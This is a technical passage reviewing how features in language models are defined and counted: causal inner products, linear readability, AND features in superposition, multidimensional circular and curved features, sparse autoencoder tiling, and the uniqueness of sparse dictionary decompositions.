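$$\langle \bar\gamma_W, \bar\gamma_Z \rangle_C = \bar\gamma_W^\top M\, \bar\gamma_Z = 0.$$

They prove that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, multiplying a concept's probe direction by $M$ gives its steering vector. In the example above, the matrix

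$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

makes $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ orthogonal, and $M(1, 0)^\top = (1, -1)^\top$, which is the vector that changed gender alone.

Finding $M$ from the concepts would require knowing the directions of very many of them. Park and his co-authors instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept gives little information about its value on a separable one. For example, knowing whether a word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leads them to $M = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Other choices also fit the assumption, because orthogonality leaves $d$ numbers in $M$ free. The researchers acknowledge that they have no principle for setting these numbers, so they use the simplest values.

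They tested this on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts such as verb tenses, plurals, capital cities and pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the vector differences between the two words in every pair but one, then checked whether the difference for the remaining pair pointed the same way. It matched the average much more closely than random pairs of words did for every concept except thing⇒part. The French⇒Spanish direction also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, which the male⇒female direction could not do. When they added a large enough male⇒female steering vector to the model's activation after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

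The test with the left-out pairs is the most informative of these. At the final layer, steering changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by the inner product from that test multiplied by the size of the push, so the steering result adds little independent evidence.

Park and his co-authors also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, but this is weaker support than it looks. Lee and colleagues report later work showing that random concepts are also nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces, and that rescaling by the covariance can make random vectors nearly orthogonal without any causal separability.

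A more basic limit, which Park and his co-authors acknowledge, is that the definition covers only the final layer. But Lee and colleagues found that experiments consistently get the clearest linear readings and the most effective steering in the middle of the network. In one study of properties such as refusal and sycophancy, both worked best at layer 15 of 28. Nobody has explained the mismatch, and a researcher who trains an SAE on a middle layer can't cite these theorems in support.

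### Concepts without an opposite

Many concepts have no natural counterfactual pairs. Lee and colleagues give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, for which Anthropic found a well-known SAE latent. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds the example of truthfulness, which doesn't correspond to particular pairs of tokens. It also notes that a single pair can fit several concepts.

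*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) follows up the LLaMA-2 work and replaces the pairs with sets of words. The attribute "animal", for instance, corresponds to the set of all animal words. A vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ represents this attribute if adding it makes an animal word more likely without affecting separable concepts or finer distinctions within the category, such as mammal versus bird.

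After the change of coordinates that turns the causal inner product into the ordinary one, this extra requirement means that every animal word must have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, and every other word must have a dot product of zero. If "dog" had a larger dot product than "cat", a push towards animals would also favour "dog" over "cat".

The shared value gives the vector a definite length, so it makes sense to add and subtract such vectors. The direction for mammal⇒bird is $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}}$. A category like {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} becomes a polytope, a solid shape with one member at each corner. Hierarchy becomes orthogonality:

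$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}},$$

so the step from "animal" to the more specific "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal" itself.

In their follow-up paper, Park and colleagues estimated vectors in Gemma-2B for 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy. For most noun categories, words left out of the estimation scored close to the predicted value, and random words scored close to zero. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the word vectors.

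This shows that the model's word vectors reflect WordNet's hierarchy, but there may be a simpler explanation than the theory. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near one another in text. The paper finds that geometry in both large language models and word2vec, a much simpler system for making word vectors, and argues that it need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

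Both versions of the definition need a list of concepts in advance, and in both sets of experiments the researchers took most of the list from an existing resource. The number of features is then the number of listed concepts that pass the test. The counterfactual definition does determine a direction, which addition and scaling alone cannot do. Once we have chosen the pairs, $\bar\gamma_W$ is unique apart from its length.

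The definition also limits how many mutually separable concepts a space can represent. The directions of such concepts are all orthogonal under the causal inner product, and a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. Taken literally, the definition therefore rules out superposition among these concepts, and researchers who want to keep the definition and allow superposition have to accept directions that are only approximately orthogonal.

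### Features as whatever a decoder can read

Another approach starts with a property of the input, $f_i$, and counts it as represented if some decoder can recover its value from the activation vector $h$. Shi and colleagues measure the quality of a decoder $\psi$ on each feature by

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \psi(h)_i)^2\big]}{\text{Var}[f_i]}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average. The feature is readable within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if $R_i^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. We also have to state which class of decoders is allowed. It could be linear decoders (a weighted sum plus a constant), linear decoders followed by ReLU (as in an SAE's encoder), sparse optimisation methods, or any function.

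The choice of class can change the answer completely. Take the earlier example of two on-or-off features stored in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each is independently on with probability $p$. The ReLU decoder fails only when both are on, and its error on each feature is then 1, so its mean squared error is $p^2$. Dividing this by the variance of each feature, $p(1-p)$, gives the share of the variance that the decoder misses:

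$$1 - R_i^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When $p$ is 5%, the decoder misses about 5% of the variance, which explains the earlier figure of 95%. The missed share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer, so $R_i^2$ approaches 1.

For the best linear decoder, $R_1^2$ is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$. If $v$ is the variance of each feature, then $h$ has variance $2v$ and its covariance with $f_1$ is $v$. So

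$$R_1^2 = \frac{v^2}{v \times 2v} = \frac12$$

for every $p$, and the same is true of $f_2$. With $p$ at 5% and a tolerance of 0.1, this one number represents both features if we allow ReLU decoders and neither if we allow only linear ones. A linear decoder can read the mixture $f_1 - f_2$ perfectly, though, so by the linear standard the mixture is a feature and its ingredients aren't.

Whether a property appears to be linearly represented also depends on how we describe it. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white discs were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my disc" versus "your disc" reached 99% on the same board. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who claims a linear representation should name the model, the layer, the feature, the data, the error measure and the tolerance. They treat whether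 the network *uses* the feature as a separate claim, which needs an intervention.

Olah considered adding "almost linearly readable" as a third condition alongside addition and scaling, but wasn't sure that it belonged in the definition. Requiring linear readability can greatly increase the number of dimensions a layer needs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study activation vectors that are sums of $m$ feature directions with at most $k$ features active at once, and ask how many dimensions are needed to recover every feature on every such input. With nonlinear decoders, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. With linear decoders, a number proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and they prove that nearly that many are necessary. Doubling the number of features that can be active at once therefore roughly doubles the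 number of dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding, but roughly quadruples the number needed for linear decoding.

In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. These results set an upper limit on how many features a layer can hold under each standard, but a given layer may hold fewer.

### Why readability is too weak

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use a stricter standard than an average score. A feature $f$ is $\varepsilon$-linearly represented if there is a read-off vector $r$ such that

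$$|r \cdot h(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$$

for every input $x$. They chose this standard because it is not enough for a plane to separate the inputs that have a feature from those that don't. Two features can both be separable in this way while no MLP layer makes their AND (whether both are on) separable.

Even the stricter standard counts far too many things as features. Suppose a layer receives $m$ on-or-off inputs, of which only a few are on at once. There are $m(m-1)/2$ possible pairs, or 4,950 for 100 inputs. Hänni and colleagues prove that a single layer with random weights almost certainly makes the AND of every pair readable, without giving each pair its own neuron to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The width it needs is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from factors that grow only with powers of $\log m$.

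We can see why from four neurons whose weights on two inputs are all $+1$ or $-1$, with no biases. To read off the AND of the inputs, we add the outputs of the two neurons that each have two weights of the same sign, subtract the outputs of the other two, and halve the result.

| Inputs | Weights (+1, +1) | Weights (−1, −1) | Weights (+1, −1) | Weights (−1, +1) | Read-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
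| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For any pair of inputs, a wide random layer contains many neurons with each combination of signs. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but averaging over many neurons makes the noise small. For a different pair, we use the same neurons and rearrange the plus and minus signs in the read-off vector.

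Other functions are just as easy to read. Adding the outputs of the last two neurons in the table gives "exactly one of the two is on". Newgas (2025) points out in *Compressed Computation* that a different linear combination can give any other truth table. By this standard, an untrained layer represents thousands of features, none of them related to what the network does.

Hänni and colleagues interpret their theorem more positively. They conclude that real networks may well compute in this way, since the networks start out with the ANDs available. Newgas found some support for this by training small networks to output the AND of every pair of 100 inputs. With 1,000 neurons and three inputs on at once, training replaced the random input weights with a pattern in which each neuron uses only two different values. When ten or more inputs were on, and especially when neurons were scarce, some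 networks instead kept their initial random input weights and relied entirely on the read-off weights.

This makes it hard to repair the definition by comparing a trained network with a random one and counting only what training added. A later layer could learn to use an AND that was readable from the start, and the comparison would discard a feature the network relies on. The theorem applies only to on-or-off inputs and wide enough layers, but it shows that we can't use readability to count a layer's features. We have to supply the list of properties ourselves, and almost any combination of them may also be readable.

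## Features with more than one dimension

The two conditions Olah kept for a linear representation, addition and scaling, allow a feature to take a continuous range of vectors instead of just one. Such a feature could be useful for representing the days of the week. They form a cycle, so a network that has to work out what day comes three days after Saturday could arrange them in a circle, which needs two dimensions.

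### Three descriptions of the same circle

Suppose a network places the seven days at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at $(1, 0)$. Neighbouring days are 51.4° apart, so Tuesday is at $(0.62, 0.78)$ and Wednesday at $(-0.22, 0.97)$. We can describe these points with any of the following:

- seven directions, one for each day, of which one is active at a time;
- two coordinates, so that Tuesday is 0.62 of the first plus 0.78 of the second;
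- one circular feature, with Tuesday at an angle of 51.4°.

Each description reproduces the points exactly, so we can't use reconstruction error to decide which is right. They differ in how simple they make the arithmetic. On the circle, moving forward two days always means turning by 102.9°. With seven directions, we need seven separate rules (Monday to Wednesday, Tuesday to Thursday and so on). With two coordinates $(x, y)$, the formula for each new coordinate uses both old ones. The new first coordinate, for example, is $-0.22x - 0.97y$. The first coordinate alone doesn't always identify the day, since 0.62 fits both Tuesday and Sunday.

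### Irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a list of $d_f$ numbers to each input in some set. The feature is active on that set. This is almost as permissive as counting every function of the input, so they add a test of whether a feature with several dimensions is really several smaller features. A feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two groups, $a$ and $b$, in one of these ways:

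- **Separable:** the groups are statistically independent, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- **Mixture:** some of the time $b$ is zero, and the rest of the time the feature is somewhere else, $p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$.

Here $w$ is between 0 and 1, $\delta(b)$ puts all its probability at $b = 0$, and the two parts of the mixture don't overlap. The feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift produces either kind of split.

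Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of a place as an example of a separable feature, and the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed, as an example of a mixture.

A feature can be arranged in a circle and still be reducible. If a network placed four equally common seasons at the corners of a square, we could rotate the square until its corners were at $(\pm1, \pm1)$, and the two coordinates would be independent yes-or-no features. The seven weekdays are also reducible if each is an exact point. A line through Monday and Tuesday contains two-sevenths of the points, so taking $b$ as the distance from that line gives a mixture. The definition, read strictly, would therefore rule out the weekday circle unless other points filled the gaps between the days.

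Real activations are noisy and rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b),$$

the smallest mutual information between the two groups under any rotation. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For the four seasons the index is 0, and for seven equally common days it is about 1.95. The mixture index is

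$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big),$$

which for a two-dimensional feature is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is 29% for the seven exact days, compared with 67% for three equally common dog breeds at the corners of an equilateral triangle. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

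Both indices depend on the data as well as on the network. Real towns cluster on continents, so even latitude and longitude are not quite independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. They considered an alternative based on whether a subspace can be split without changing the model's answers, but it requires choosing a set of prompts, and they wanted to search for features without deciding in advance what to look for.

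### Finding the circles and moving the day

Engels and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to search for multidimensional features. If an SAE had only two latents for a circle, both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE should instead learn many latents that point in various directions within the circle's plane, each similar in direction to its neighbours. The team therefore grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations using one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes.

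In GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two indices. In Mistral 7B, with 65,536 latents, they found the weekday and month circles again, but no other obviously interesting and irreducible features among the roughly 2,000 clusters they inspected by hand. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the method misses them.

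They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it has both circles, so a model can have a circle without being able to do this arithmetic with it.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers trained a linear probe to find the plane in which the starting day or month lay on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position in that plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

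The plane found by clustering SAE latents worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the day in the probe's plane made the new answer score 2.58 higher than the original on average, compared with 2.01 for the SAE's plane. At layer 6, using the SAE's plane made the new answer score 2.32 higher, while the plane from the layer-8 probe had practically no effect.

Engels and colleagues also tested points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answers indicated that the angle encodes the day. These results are good evidence that the model uses information about the day contained in the plane. They are weaker evidence that the circle is a single unit, because moving a point around a circle is the same intervention as changing two coordinates together.

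### Rays, and how many features a circle contains

In the Anthropic update that introduced the two conditions, Olah describes a multidimensional feature as a manifold (a smooth curve or surface) with a ray from the origin through each of its points. Distance along a ray represents intensity, so a change in meaning must change the angle. The GPT-2 circles fit this description. The reconstructed activations in each cluster usually varied most in intensity, which changes the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone.

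A probe or steering vector for Tuesday needs only the direction that corresponds to Tuesday, so it can work whether the network has a separate Tuesday feature or a single two-dimensional feature with the weekdays arranged in a circle. Much of the evidence that features are directions is therefore compatible with both.

Asking how many features the weekday circle contains is badly posed, because the answer depends on what we count. There is one manifold, but there are two coordinates, seven named days and infinitely many rays. No ray is privileged, so the circle itself gives no reason to stop at seven. We could still ask how many manifolds a network has, but the answer depends on when we judge a manifold to be irreducible, and the two indices measure irreducibility only by degree.

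Olah proposes continuity as a reason to describe a representation as one manifold rather than a collection of features that occur together. If a network represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous representation. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next. Mistral's circles also had a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

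This fills some of the gaps between the seven exact points, and those gaps were why the points counted as a mixture. But seven separate directions can produce the same positions. For example, adding the Tuesday and Wednesday directions, each at a strength of about 0.55, gives the point on the circle halfway between the two days. Engels and colleagues only plotted the early and late phrases, so we don't know whether Mistral uses the difference between them.

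### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail why a model might need several dimensions for one quantity. The paper examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input tokens don't come with their lengths.

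When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and they needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance. The model therefore doesn't seem to store the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe can predict it from the residual stream with an $R^2$ of 0.985. When they removed this six-dimensional subspace, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and substituted the average activation for other counts within the subspace, which was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

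One reason for the extra dimensions is to keep nearby values distinguishable. If 150 counts lay along one ray, spaced far enough apart to distinguish despite noise, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. A curve through several dimensions can keep the counts apart with vectors of similar length, without giving each count its own perpendicular direction.

The model also uses several dimensions because it has to compare the current count with the line width. Some of its attention heads do this by transforming both vectors and taking their dot product. In one dimension, that amounts to multiplying two numbers, and the product keeps rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. In several dimensions, a head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The transformation raises the cosine similarity between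 the best-matching count and width directions from about 0.25 to nearly 1. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output gives a finer estimate of the space left.

This is stronger evidence for a multidimensional unit than the weekday interventions, because it identifies an operation that would not work on a single coordinate.

### How sparse autoencoders tile a manifold

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through individual latents. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, they found ten that followed the character count, each active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. For most counts, about two were active at once. Together, the ten closely reconstructed the curve.

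The SAE's loss function encourages this. On the weekday circle, an SAE with seven latents needs a total strength of about 1.11 to reconstruct the point midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. An additional latent at that point would need a strength of only 1, which would lower the L1 penalty. Adding latents in the smaller gaps that remain would lower it further, but by less each time.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worried that large SAEs might spend their latents on ever finer tiles instead of finding rarer features. In their mathematical model, the $i$th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and an SAE that gives it $n$ latents has a loss of $n^{-\beta}$ on it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number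 of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only about 6.8 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether real SAEs behave this badly, because nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. SAEs trained on a toy circle tiled it with dozens of latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the origin, the SAEs stopped tiling and their loss soon levelled off. The cones in GPT-2 have that kind of variation, which is a reason to hope that SAEs don't tile them either.

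Experiments on a larger model are less encouraging. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, rebuilds all of it.
- **Shattering:** different latents cover different parts, with little overlap.
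- **Dilution:** many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group is sufficient.

On average, reconstructions of manifolds such as colours, temperatures and years kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number that capture would require, which points to dilution. For the manifold of years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. A researcher looking at only one of these latents could easily miss that it was part of a representation of time.

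It is also hard to tell which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents from each of three known manifolds and tried to group them by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, but the groups did not match the manifolds. This may help explain why the earlier search found so few circles, though the test used only nine latents.

Patterns of joint activity worked better. Bhalla and colleagues set $s_i$ to $+1$ when latent $i$ is active and $-1$ when it is not, and fitted an Ising model, borrowed from physics:

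$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires, so $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents. This link tends to be positive when the latents jointly span a manifold and negative when they cover separate parts of it, because they then rarely fire together. A strong link of either sign is therefore a reason to group them. The method recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard it as a workaround, because latents with mixed roles make the pattern of links less clear.

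### Can one-dimensional features do the same job?

A defender of one-dimensional features can reply that none of this requires a new kind of unit. Olah thinks it plausible that any multidimensional feature can be understood as a collection of one-dimensional features that form a basis for the manifold. The ten character-count latents are an example, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that the latents and the curve describe the same object. They favor the curve because it is simpler. Describing the model's computation with latents alone breaks it into many small pieces and interactions, and they call the extra effort of understanding it a "complexity tax".

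The reply is correct about what one-dimensional features can express, but we still have to say which basis is right. When Engels and colleagues trained SAEs with ten latents on a uniform toy circle, the latents spread around it. There was no natural choice of directions, because any rotation of a good set would have been equally good.

The character-count curve seems to be different, because Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of three sizes divided it into very similar ranges. They call this division "in some sense canonical" and suspect that the start of the line provides a fixed point from which the ranges develop. A plain circle has no such point, although the seven named days might provide some on the weekday circle. The number of character-count latents is still not completely fixed, since the researchers also found three that covered roughly the same range but responded differently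 to the width of the line.

### Storing order by size

Circles and curves are still compatible with addition and scaling. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a possible exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and update a single state vector.

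The smallest networks appeared to use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and to encode its position with the vector's length. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to remove the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

Here is a simplified version. Let A be $(1, 0)$ and B be $(0, 1)$, and multiply the first, second and third tokens by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

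$$(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).$$

The largest part of $(1.01, 0.1)$ is $(1, 0)$, which shows that the first token is A. Subtracting it leaves $(0.01, 0.1)$, whose largest part shows that the second token is B. Subtracting that part leaves $(0.01, 0)$, so the third token is A. The digits of the original first coordinate, 1.01, show which positions contain A, but no weighted sum of the coordinates can extract the middle digit.

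Csordás and colleagues tested the idea by trying to change one or more tokens in the state vector and checking whether the network then produced the altered sequence. One method looked for a linear subspace for each token, and another looked for one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. A third added the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the share of successful changes for networks with state vectors of different sizes.

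| Method | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The scaling method also works on the large networks, which do have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion representation. The argument depends on the linear methods failing on the small networks. The subspace search succeeded on equally small networks that didn't receive their own previous outputs as input, so it's less likely that the search fails just because a network is small.

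In the onion code, the state is still a sum of vectors, but a vector's length represents position instead of how strongly a feature is present, with longer vectors meaning earlier positions. We could restore the formula by treating "A in first place" and "A in third place" as separate on-or-off features, but both would have the same direction, so a dictionary of directions couldn't distinguish them.

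This is a counterexample to the claim that all networks represent everything they use as directions, which is how Csordás and colleagues interpret the strong linear hypothesis. It is less clear how much this matters for language models. The code suits a task in which the network retrieves tokens in a fixed order, and it was the sole solution only in the smallest networks, where a separate direction for each of 30 symbols in each of nine positions would have required fitting 270 directions into at most 64 dimensions. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models may face similar pressure because they also have to fit many features into a relatively small residual stream, but the study did not test any transformers.

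## When a sparse decomposition is unique

An activation vector can be written as a sum of scaled directions in many ways. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to choose one, on the assumption that only a few directions are active at once. If only one decomposition satisfied that assumption, "the correct features" would at least have a definite meaning. Signal processing researchers worked out the conditions for such uniqueness well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

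### A known dictionary

Suppose we know the dictionary and want only the strengths. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions, so that $x = Dz$, and call the code $z$ $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the theory, which depends on the *spark* of $D$, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. Columns are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero.

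If $x$ had two different $k$-sparse codes, $z$ and $z'$, then $D(z - z') = 0$. The difference $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so $D$ would have a linearly dependent set of at most $2k$ columns. A spark greater than $2k$ rules this out, so every $k$-sparse code is unique. The converse also holds, because we can split a linear dependence among $2k$ or fewer columns into two different $k$-sparse codes for the same vector. PlanetMath's *uniqueness of a sparse solution* credits the full equivalence to Donoho and Elad.

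Take the two-dimensional dictionary

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt2.$$

Any two of these directions are independent, but $d_1 + d_2 - \sqrt2\,d_3 = 0$, so the spark is 3 and the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for one-term codes. The vector $(1, 1)$ has the one-term code $\sqrt2\,d_3$ and the two-term code $d_1 + d_2$. Here we can still get a definite answer by asking for the fewest terms. The vector $(2, 1)$ is worse, because it has no one-term code and three codes with two terms:

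$$2d_1 + d_2 \;=\; d_1 + \sqrt2\,d_3 \;=\; 2\sqrt2\,d_3 - d_2.$$

SAEs usually require non-negative strengths, which eliminates only the last of these. The L1 penalty then favours the second code, because its strengths add up to 2.41 instead of 3. It would favour that code whichever one the network used.

In $d$ dimensions the spark is at most $d + 1$, and a dictionary with random Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability one. In 768 dimensions, such a dictionary would have unique codes of up to 384 terms. Learned dictionaries can have a much lower spark. An SAE that tiles the weekday circle has several latents in one plane, and any three directions in a plane are dependent, so its spark is at most 3. Two exactly opposite directions reduce the spark to 2. One such group removes the guarantee for the whole dictionary, although codes that don't involve the group may still be unique.

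Computing the spark requires a search through combinations of columns, so researchers often use the *mutual coherence* $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different columns. Suppose $s$ columns of length one are dependent, and $c$ is the largest of their weights in absolute value. The other $s - 1$ columns have to cancel the column with that weight, and each can contribute at most $\mu c$ in its direction. Therefore $(s-1)\mu \ge 1$, the spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and $k$-sparse codes are unique whenever

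$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right).$$

For the three-vector dictionary, $\mu$ is 0.71 and the bound is 1.21, so it again covers only one-term codes. In larger dictionaries, the coherence bound is often far too cautious. Any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.0325, so the bound cannot guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 terms. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of this size with 40 active latents. A single pair of latents with a cosine similarity of 0.5 would reduce the guarantee to one term.

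Coherence also depends on the coordinates, because an invertible change of coordinates can change the angles between directions. It leaves the exact codes and the spark the same.

### An unknown dictionary

An SAE has to learn the directions as well as the strengths. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, asked when the data determine both. Some ambiguity always remains, because we can list the directions in a different order, or double a direction and halve its strength. Hillar and Sommer proved that no other ambiguity is left if:

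- the true dictionary has a spark greater than $2k$;
- every data point is exactly a sum of at most $k$ directions, with no noise;
- any rival dictionary has the same number of directions, $m$, and also uses at most $k$ at a time;
- the data contain enough examples of every possible combination of $k$ directions.

The rival dictionary does not have to satisfy the spark condition itself. If the strengths are random, $k + 1$ examples of each combination are enough with probability one. Ten directions have 45 two-term combinations, so 135 examples are enough.

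When $k = 1$, the data include a multiple of each true direction. A rival decomposition must match each of these with a multiple of one of its own directions, and no single direction can match two true ones because the true directions aren't parallel. So the rival's directions must be the true ones, reordered and rescaled. When $k = 2$, the data points built from $d_1$ and $d_2$ fill one plane, and those built from $d_1$ and $d_3$ fill another. Roughly speaking, the rival has to reproduce both planes, and because they meet only along $d_1$, it must include that direction too.

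With 4,096 directions and 40 active at a time, the same formula gives about $10^{98}$ examples. Hillar and Sommer present such numbers as sufficient, so a much smaller number might be enough. The requirement that every combination appear is harder to justify, since many combinations of features may never occur in real text. Uniqueness also depends on fixing the number of directions in the rival decomposition. With unlimited directions, a rival could assign each data point its own direction and represent everything with one-term codes.

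Independent component analysis (ICA) instead assumes that the underlying variables are statistically independent. If the mixing is linear and at most one variable is Gaussian, this also determines the variables up to order and scale. In *nonlinear* ICA, where the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, independence no longer determines the variables. For example, if two independent Gaussian variables have mean zero and equal variance, we can rotate each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin without changing the distribution. The new coordinates are therefore also independent, but each mixes both of the old ones. The same construction works for other continuous distributions, because we can first convert each variable to a Gaussian.

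Nonlinear ICA therefore needs either a restriction on the mixing function or extra information, such as the order of the data in time. The dictionary theorems avoid the problem by assuming that features add linearly, but whether they do in a real network is part of what we want to find out.

### How often features can occur together

SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, and their encoders are simple, so we can't assume that they inherit these guarantees. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE that uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder and has no biases or L1 penalty. Cui and colleagues assume that activations are linear mixtures of non-negative features, each of which is zero with probability $S$, independently of the others. They prove that the network's own directions minimise the SAE's reconstruction error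 if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons.

The strengths can still be wrong. In one of their examples, the directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the true strengths are $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$. These produce the activation vector $(0.5, 0.2)$, from which the SAE recovers strengths of $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. It reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the second feature has only a fifth of its true strength and the third is missing. The dictionary contains two opposite directions, so its spark is 2, and both sets of strengths produce exactly the same activation. No decoder can tell from that activation which set produced it.

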